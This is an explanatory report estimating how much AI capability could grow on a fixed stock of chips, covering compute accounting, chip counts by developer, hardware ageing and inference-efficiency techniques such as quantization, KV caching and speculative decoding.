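# How far AI could progress on a fixed stock of chips

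## Fixed hardware and the stages of making a model

Fixed hardware means that no AI chips are added to the existing stock after a given date. Owners of the chips already in data centres keep using them to train models, test ideas and serve users. Nobody has observed this situation, because AI companies have bought more chips every year. Estimating how far AI could progress therefore requires adding up the gains from each way a developer can improve a model without new chips.

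The stock of chips could freeze because so much of the supply runs through Taiwan. According to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, Taiwan makes over 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, and even chips from American factories go there for packaging, the last stage of assembly. Demand already exceeds supply, as the head of TSMC, Taiwan's dominant chipmaker, said in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Maruccia, in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, put the output of TSMC's most advanced lines at a third of what customers wanted. This kind of shortage only slows the growth of the stock, but a blockade of Taiwan would nearly stop it.

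Compute is the amount of calculation that a job uses or a chip can do. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. H100-equivalents measure a chip's computing power relative to the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real jobs run below the peak because the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job uses.

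A hypothetical laboratory owns one million H100-equivalents. It uses 50 per cent to serve users, 40 per cent to run experiments that try out ideas (its experiment compute) and 10 per cent for final training runs, though real developers divide their chips in varying proportions. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the 100,000 training chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^26 in a run of 90 days.

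### From raw text to a working product

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely.

Arithmetic is the main limit here, and pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The example laboratory's training chips would do this in a little over two hours if such a small model could keep them all in use.

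Links between chips matter almost as much. A large model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would take centuries to process the training text, so developers spread both over thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results and corrections at every step. Slow links leave the arithmetic units idle, so a million chips scattered over many sites are less useful for pretraining than a million at one site. Data also limits pretraining, because good human text is finite and a model learns less from each repetition of the same pages.

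All training after this point is called post-training. Its simplest form is fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects a much smaller set of texts that show the behaviour it wants, such as questions with good answers, and continues training the model on them. This step is limited by the supply of good examples and hardly at all by compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey from before the current generation of models, found that fine-tuning typically cost under 1 per cent as much as the original training.

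Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the example answers with a score. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Developers generate many rollouts of each task because the algorithm learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that the model always solves or always fails. According to an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct final answers, not for the steps in between, and the model still developed long chains of reasoning.

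The supply of checkable tasks limits this method. A proof assistant can verify a mathematical proof automatically, and unit tests can do something similar for code. The Epoch essay contrasts these with video editing, where feedback on a single cut is expensive and infrequent. More recently, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This failure fits the same pattern, though it is only one task, judged by one organisation's staff.

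RL also loads the hardware differently from pretraining, because much of its compute goes into inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so with a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each, it can write about 48 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units could handle thousands of tokens in that time, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Developers close much of the gap by processing many requests together, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every request.

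Chipmakers address the same problem by placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor in a single package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has eight such stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and the packaging step is one of the tightest constraints in the supply chain. A developer with a fixed stock is limited to the memory its chips came with.

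Distillation trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model answers many prompts, the developer discards the answers it can tell are wrong, and the smaller model trains on the rest. Most of the compute goes to running the stronger model. The method requires an existing strong model, and the smaller model's size limits how much it can learn.

The last stage is serving, which means running inference for paying users. Memory bandwidth limits serving as it limits RL. Developers can hold back RL rollouts until they have a large batch to process together, but they can't delay users' requests for long.

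### How the main route to progress changed

Until about 2023, a developer that wanted a better model mostly pretrained a bigger one on more text. By the usual rough estimate, each GPT generation up to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, although OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4. Increases that large need new chips. The example laboratory could raise its training compute tenfold by shutting down its service and its experiments and giving every chip to one run. To reach a hundredfold increase, that run would have to last 900 days.

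Late in 2024, OpenAI's o1 introduced another way to improve models, and R1 followed soon after. Both are reasoning models, trained mainly by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. People had already tried asking older models to think for longer, but Epoch AI notes that the returns diminished sharply with a model like the original GPT-4. Reinforcement learning produced models that made good use of the extra length.

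Developers have since been able to scale RL compute and test-time compute as well as pretraining. Test-time compute is the compute used to produce one answer, and it grows with longer reasoning, repeated attempts or several agents working on the same problem. RL compute was small at first. The Epoch essay cites an estimate of about $1 million for the RL phase of R1's training, when leading developers often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining. A developer could therefore multiply its RL compute several times over without many more chips.

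On a fixed stock, though, more RL leaves the example laboratory with fewer chips for pretraining or experiments, and longer answers take up more of the half of the stock that serves users. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of scaling improves results.

A recent finding suggests that progress can speed up without a matching change in training compute. METR studied Anthropic's internal research and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The researchers were confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. The finding concerns only the speed-up, not all of the progress, and Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed.

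### Putting unlike gains in one unit

A new training recipe, a cleaner data set and a calculator that the model can call may all improve a model, but on different tests and by percentages that cannot be compared. The usual remedy is to express each gain as a multiple of training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance with current methods. Epoch AI plots capability against training compute, and a better method shifts the curve to the left. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* follows Epoch's wording and describes it as the increase in scale needed to match a model's performance "absent innovation".

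If the example laboratory finds a method that reaches the same result with half the FLOP, its 100,000 training chips can do what previously took 200,000. Its effective compute for training doubles without any added chips.

That case is simple because the method acts on pretraining itself. For improvements made after pretraining, Davidson and colleagues defined the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C before and after adding the improvement, then estimate C', the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score. The gain is C'/C.

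Their worked example was Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned, with about 0.1 per cent of its pretraining compute, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, it beat GPT-3, which they estimated had used 20 times as much training compute. A plain model would therefore have needed more than 20C to match Toolformer, so 20 is a lower bound on the gain for those tests. On question answering, the larger model that Toolformer beat had used about 7 times its compute, so the lower bound for the same improvement is about 7.

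The size of the gain depends on the test, sometimes heavily. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, has a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. More pretraining tends to improve performance broadly, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic is worth much less than 20 times the pretraining. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also left open how large the total gain is when a developer combines several improvements, so it isn't safe to multiply the individual gains together.

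The ratio C'/C also leaves out the compute used for inference, which matters when hardware is fixed. In one method from the survey, a model writes 100 candidate solutions to a problem and a second model picks the best. The gain was above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much inference compute. A developer that can buy more chips may treat this as an expense. If the example laboratory used the method for every request when its serving chips were already full, it could handle only about one in 200 of its requests.

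### Time horizon, the measure of capability

Compute multiples do not measure what the resulting model can do. A common measure of this is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the work. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which humans and AI agents attempted the same 170 tasks.

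METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the geometric mean of their successful times gives the length of each task. For some tasks, METR uses expert estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the probability of success at each task length, then finds the length at which that probability is 50 per cent. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

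The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works unattended; agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human baseline is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than an experienced employee would. Horizons also differ between fields. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

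When METR (2026) released its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it calculated that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days across models since 2019. The doublings are not equally hard, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

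The writer Ramez Naam makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far shorter horizons than the benchmark does, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, which has published less detail. But METR's own follow-up work is consistent with his argument, since agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. The horizon is best read as a measure of clean, checkable technical work, which also suits reinforcement learning.

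The measure also has a ceiling. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Placing the 50 per cent point requires enough tasks that the model fails, and few such tasks were left for the best models. The lengths of the longest tasks were also the least certain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more. Small choices in the analysis then start to affect the result. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

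METR published its next round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. The May warning still applies to any Time Horizon 1.1 reading above 16 hours.

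## Counting the chips and what they are used for

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centres need time to install the chips they buy. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. If deliveries stopped, the stock in operation would therefore still grow by 25% or more over the following months, as data centres installed the chips they already had.

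Chipmakers rarely publish sales figures, so researchers estimate them. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025) divide Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from AI chips by an estimated average price. They estimate sales of Google's chips, called TPUs, starting from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and Amazon's Trainium chips starting from the size of the data centres that hold them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

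A freeze would interrupt rapid growth. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

Epoch AI calculates these totals by dividing a chip's peak rate in 8-bit operations by the H100's, so they leave out memory, which often limits serving. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), attributes most of the gap to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73 per cent of the inference capacity but only half of the peak compute. The inference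 figures are calculated potential, and in a test with one large model, a Blackwell system reached about half of the calculated rate. Still, a million H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips can probably serve many more users than a million H100s.

### How much each developer uses

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none and rent from companies like these. For estimating progress, use matters more than ownership. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers all the chips available to a developer for research, training and inference, whoever owns them.

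The table gives December 2025 figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows each median as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably in operation.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
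| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the power capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into chips. An H100 with its share of the server and other computing equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the same power would run 2.3 million H100-equivalents of GB200s. OpenAI had a mixture of chips, which Epoch AI infers from what Nvidia was selling when OpenAI added the power, and the resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

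The interval allows for rounding, for the delay between sale and installation, and for a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI also checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year at the rental prices of the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

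The Anthropic figure rests on weaker evidence because the power estimate of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, though cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. The number of chips that Google and Meta own is known, but outsiders can only guess how they are divided between the AI laboratory, cloud customers and advertising.

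Even OpenAI uses only 10 to 15 per cent of the running stock, so a rich developer could keep expanding under a worldwide freeze by outbidding the companies that now use the rest. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers with 20 per cent of the world's compute expand a third faster than the world as a whole, and their share doubles in two and a half years. If the world's stock were fixed, every chip they gained would come from another user. The example laboratory keeps its million chips throughout, so the gains worked out for it do not include the effect of acquiring more chips.

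### Serving, research and final runs

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference. The R&D share was higher in 2024.

Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October. Companies submit this document before selling shares to the American public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $2.38 billion on serving customers. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the compute, against at most 44 per cent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, cost up to $640 million more, which would bring all serving to about a third. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training,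 research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Anthropic reported that customers wanted more than its chips could supply, so the low share doesn't indicate weak demand. The company does not disclose how it divides its chips between uses. The boundary between inference and research is also blurred, because when an employee uses Claude to write research code, that inference is counted as research in the accounts.

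Final training runs take a minority of R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, MiniMax $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Spending outside the final runs paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

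The two Chinese companies disclosed total R&D compute spending, not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu therefore estimated the FLOP behind each released model and converted them into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives the number of chip-hours. They used a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the 16-bit rate of the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak and slower links. They assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and fine-tuning and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. These ranges alone can change the estimated cost of a given pretraining run almost fivefold. The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, and they assumed a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for it in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. They also matched each period's spending to models released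 about a quarter later, because developers pay for compute months before a release.

To account for uncertainty in their inputs, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. The share MiniMax spent on final training runs depends heavily on one product, the Hailuo video generator. They estimate that one version, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is too low, because they could not remove Hailuo's research costs from the total. The interval is wide enough that MiniMax's share may not differ from OpenAI's. Denain and Wu had expected developers behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share on final runs, but estimates for three companies, with such wide margins of error, are not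 enough to show whether this is true.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP, because experiments often leave chips idle between jobs, after crashes and during debugging, while engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30 per cent utilisation and the rest of its R&D 15 per cent, the 9.6 per cent of spending that went on final runs would have bought about 17 per cent of the FLOP. Most R&D compute would still have gone to something other than final runs.

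### The example laboratory's final run

The example laboratory is assumed to use 50% of its compute for serving, 40% for experiments and 10% for final runs, which are round numbers chosen for simplicity. The serving share matches OpenAI's in 2025 and exceeds Anthropic's in 2026. Final runs get a fifth of the R&D compute, which is close to their share of spending at MiniMax and about twice their share at OpenAI.

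A utilisation of 30 per cent, inside Denain and Wu's range, is a safer assumption than the 40 per cent used earlier. One run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds) then gives:

100,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The result would be 1.2 × 10^26 at 15 per cent and 2.7 × 10^26 at 35 per cent. The run takes 216 million chip-hours, so renting the chips at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour would cost between $324 million and $648 million.

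Moving 10 percentage points of the fleet from serving to the final run would double the run's compute to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory would lose a fifth of its serving capacity, and if its serving chips were already fully used, it would have to turn away a fifth of its requests. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate, withdrawing 100,000 chips from serving for 90 days would cost the example laboratory $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion in revenue, several times the rental value of the chips. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the laboratory could drop free users and its least profitable requests first.

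Anthropic recently bought $5 billion of short-term computing when demand exceeded its capacity, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can get extra capacity like this only if another user gives it up.

Giving the final run all the experiment compute would make the run five times larger, about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, without turning away any customers. But for those 90 days the laboratory could not test new methods, generate synthetic data on its experiment chips or try out the next model's recipe at small scale.

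Either move can enlarge the final run only once. After the laboratory has doubled its final run by taking chips from serving, the next run will be the same size unless it takes more, and no run can use more than the whole fleet. The possible increase depends on the starting split. If final runs took only 9.6 per cent of R&D compute, the same share they took of OpenAI's R&D spending, then giving them all the R&D chips, half the fleet, could make them about ten times larger.

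In an essay on why the growth of compute is likely to slow, Epoch AI expected that leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. This projection assumed that their total stock would also grow, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's growth at about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, two years of fivefold growth would require only about a fivefold increase in training's share. On a fixed stock, the same increase would sustain the pace for one year. The example laboratory could sustain it for about 17 months if it stopped serving users and running experiments.

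### How a fixed stock shrinks

Epoch AI leaves chip retirements out of its totals. It notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifespan is controversial, and that retirements hardly matter while the stock is growing so fast. Under a freeze the stock would stop growing, so every lost chip would reduce the total.

Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on 16,384 H100s and recorded what interrupted the run. Over 54 days there were 419 unplanned interruptions, of which Meta attributed 148 to faulty chips and 72 to errors in the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been 1.3 per cent in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. The rate of permanent loss is probably well below this, because a restart clears many errors. The chips were fairly new, though, and older ones may fail more often.

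If the example laboratory lost 9 per cent of its chips each year, its million chips would fall to about 750,000 in three years. At 3 per cent, about 910,000 would remain.

Ageing would remove little of a fixed stock at first and most of it later. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, and that data centres installed 2.7 times as much compute that year as in 2024. About two-thirds of the compute was therefore under a year old at the end of 2025, a quarter was between one and two years old, and less than a tenth was older. If every chip worked for exactly five years and deliveries had stopped at the end of 2025, the world would lose less than a tenth of its compute by the end of 2028, another quarter during 2029 and the rest during 2030. Real chips would not fail on schedule, and owners who could not buy replacements would keep old ones running for as long as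 they worked.

Technicians can repair servers with power supplies, cables and circuit boards from dead ones, and factories outside the chip supply chain could go on making many of these parts. Chips are harder to repair because the processor and memory stacks are sealed in one package, so a laboratory has to replace the whole unit from its own stock. At the 9 per cent annual rate, a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would need about 2,200 replacements, which the example laboratory would take from the chips it uses for experiments.

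If the laboratory kept the same split between uses, the final run would shrink as the fleet did, from 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP to between 1.7 and 2.1 × 10^26 after three years. Better methods would have to make up this loss of 9 to 25 per cent before they produced any progress.

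## Getting more work out of the same chips

Better software can make up some of that loss, because chips rarely run near their limits. A chip's throughput is the useful work it does per second, which engineers count in tokens for language models. Arithmetic rate, memory size, bandwidth between memory and processor, and the network between chips can each limit throughput. Usually one of these is the bottleneck while the others have spare capacity. A software change helps only if it relieves the bottleneck, so the same change can double throughput on one job and do nothing for another.

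### Numbers with fewer bits

A chip stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. The usual 16-bit training format keeps between two and three significant digits. Moving to 8 bits halves the memory the parameters take up, the time the chip needs to read them, and the network traffic wherever chips exchange 8-bit numbers. It also doubles the H100's peak arithmetic rate, to about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Moving to 4 bits halves the memory again, and on Blackwell chips it can roughly double the arithmetic rate again. The H100 can store parameters at 4 bits but has to convert them to wider numbers before multiplying, so it saves memory and bandwidth without speeding up the arithmetic.

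Storing parameters in 4 bits reduces accuracy, since a 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes. In the common format these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To limit the loss, developers group parameters into small blocks and store one more precise scaling factor for each block. For example, if a block contains 0.021, 0.038, −0.031 and 0.060, the chip can use a scaling factor of 0.01 and store 2, 4, −3 and 6. Multiplying these by the factor gives values close to the originals. If the block also contained a value of 6.0, the factor would have to be 1, and the four small values would all round to zero. Smaller blocks limit how many parameters a large value affects, but they need more scaling factors. One 8-bit factor for every 16 parameters raises storage from 4 bits to 4.5 bits per parameter.

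Developers can also reduce the accuracy lost to rounding by leaving the most sensitive layers at 8 or 16 bits, running sample text through the model to choose the scaling factors, or continuing to train the model with the rounding switched on so that its parameters adapt to the errors.

Low precision is harder to use in training than in inference because a single update may change a parameter by a ten-thousandth of its value, which is too small to represent in 8 bits. Developers therefore do the multiplications in 8 bits but apply the updates to a master copy of the parameters kept in 16 or 32 bits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely this way in 2024. Training at 4 bits is newer and less tested.

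Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *InferenceX v2* that DeepSeek's R1 scored very slightly higher when run at 8 bits than at 4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is so easy for R1 that it would hide most of the damage from lower precision. Patel and colleagues also warn that developers often tune compressed models on the popular tests, so a model may score well and still disappoint its users.

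### Faster kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A poorly written kernel leaves arithmetic units idle while they wait for data.

A better kernel can make attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the ones before it, more efficient. For a text of 8,000 tokens, a simple kernel computes a table of 64 million scores for each of the model's many attention heads. At two bytes a score, each table takes up 128 megabytes. That is more than the chip's fast on-board memory can hold, so the kernel writes the table to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, a kernel in wide use since 2022, gives mathematically the same result but works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory, without ever writing out the whole table. Kernel fusion uses a similar idea for other operations, merging two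 or three successive kernels into one so that the intermediate results stay on the processor.

Both methods mainly ease memory bandwidth limits without adding latency. They take skilled engineering time, however, and engineers have to repeat much of the work for each family of chips. Numerically unstable kernels can also raise throughput while making answers worse, so Patel and colleagues check the accuracy of the configurations they benchmark. These checks have already exposed faults in one way of running attention for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

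### Batching and the attention cache

An H100 can read a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters from memory only about 48 times a second, so its throughput depends on how many requests it handles in each batch. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the chip could do enough 8-bit arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second. Memory bandwidth would limit throughput until the batch reached about 300 requests.

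Good software also keeps each batch of requests full. If a server waits for the longest answer in a batch before starting new requests, a 100-token answer leaves its place empty for most of the time needed to generate a 1,000-token one. Modern serving programs fill each place with a new request as soon as it becomes free.

With larger batches, each user receives tokens more slowly. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Opus 4.6 ran about 2.5 times as fast for about 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues think it did this by trading throughput for speed, without new hardware. The price includes a profit margin, so we can't infer from it exactly how much throughput Anthropic gave up.

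In practice a chip often runs out of memory long before the batch reaches 300. To avoid recomputing attention from the beginning for every new token, the chip stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in the conversation. Engineers call this store the attention cache or KV cache. For a model built like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so an 8,000-token conversation fills 2.6 gigabytes.

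An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. With 8-bit parameters, 10 gigabytes remain for the cache, which is enough for three such conversations. Reading the parameters and the cache takes about 23 milliseconds, so the chip writes at most 129 tokens a second. With 4-bit parameters, 45 gigabytes remain. The chip then holds 17 conversations and writes up to about 715 tokens a second, about 5.5 times as many.

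The gain from 4-bit parameters nearly disappears if the operator spreads the model over eight chips. Their 640 gigabytes of memory can hold 217 conversations with 8-bit parameters and 230 with 4-bit ones, only 6 per cent more, because the cache fills most of the space. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 would double the number of conversations to about 460. Even then, writing tokens would use only about 17 per cent of the chips' peak 8-bit arithmetic rate.

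Compressing the cache reduces both the memory it takes up and the bandwidth the chip needs to read it at every step, but the model may lose details from early in a long conversation. Some methods also drop parts of the cache or let each token attend to only some earlier tokens, and these methods may need a model trained for them.

Reusing the cache doesn't reduce output quality. An agent sends its whole history back to the model after every step. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each of 50 steps. Without reuse, the chips process 1.7 million tokens of history. If the operator keeps the cache between steps, they process 59,000, or about a 29th as many. Keeping the cache saves arithmetic but takes up memory while the agent waits for a tool. Serving programs can move idle caches to cheaper storage and send the next step to the server that already has the history.

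Operators can also save memory bandwidth on mixture-of-experts models by sharing one copy of the model across more chips. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has about 670 billion parameters. If 32 chips share a single copy, each chip reads about 21 billion parameters at each step. If the operator instead runs five groups of eight chips, each group reads a full copy, so the same parameters are read from memory five times. Sharing one copy moves the load to the network, because each chip has to send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert.

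### Separating prompts from answers

A chip serves a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, and its speed at arithmetic is the limit. It then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding, which is limited by memory bandwidth.

When prefill and decoding share the same chips, each new prompt interrupts the answers already being generated. An 8,000-token prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model requires about 1.1 × 10^15 operations, which would take an H100 more than half a second even at its peak 8-bit speed. In that time the chip could have run 24 decoding steps for every other user. Operators therefore run prefill on one pool of chips and decoding on another, and set the batch size and number of chips separately for each.

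Running prefill and decoding on separate chips mainly eases limits on arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and it does not change the model's answers. It adds network traffic, because the 2.6-gigabyte cache has to move to a decoding chip after prefill. At the 50 to 100 gigabytes a second that Patel and colleagues give for ordinary links between Nvidia servers, the transfer takes 26 to 52 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

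In their tests of DeepSeek's models, using separate chips beat sharing them at almost every speed on Nvidia's hardware. On AMD's MI355X, separation did better only with large batches and slow output, probably because AMD's kernels were poorly optimised.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The check takes little extra time when memory bandwidth is the limit, because the chip reads the parameters once whether it processes one token or five.

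Suppose that the draft model proposes k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a. The large model discards everything after the first wrong guess and supplies the correct token itself, so every pass yields at least one token. If all the guesses are right, the pass yields one more token after them. The expected yield is then

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

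If writing one draft token takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the whole cycle takes 1 + kc passes' worth of time, and

speed-up = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ [(1 − a)(1 + kc)]

With four draft tokens, an acceptance rate of 80 per cent and a draft model that takes 5 per cent as long per token as the large model, each cycle yields an average of 3.36 tokens in the time of 1.2 ordinary passes, a speed-up of 2.8 times. If the large model accepts only half the guesses, the speed-up falls to 1.6 times. Drafting eight tokens instead of four raises the speed-up to 3.1 times at 80 per cent acceptance but lowers it to 1.4 times at 50 per cent. The formula treats the guesses as independent, which isn't quite right because some passages are much more predictable than others.

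It also assumes that the check takes almost no extra time. In a batch large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, checking five positions takes about five times as long as writing one token. The chip would do five tokens' worth of work to keep 3.36, so throughput would fall by about a third. Patel and colleagues found smaller improvements at large batch sizes, as expected. Mixture-of-experts models also gain less, because the extra tokens may use additional experts, which the chip then has to read from memory.

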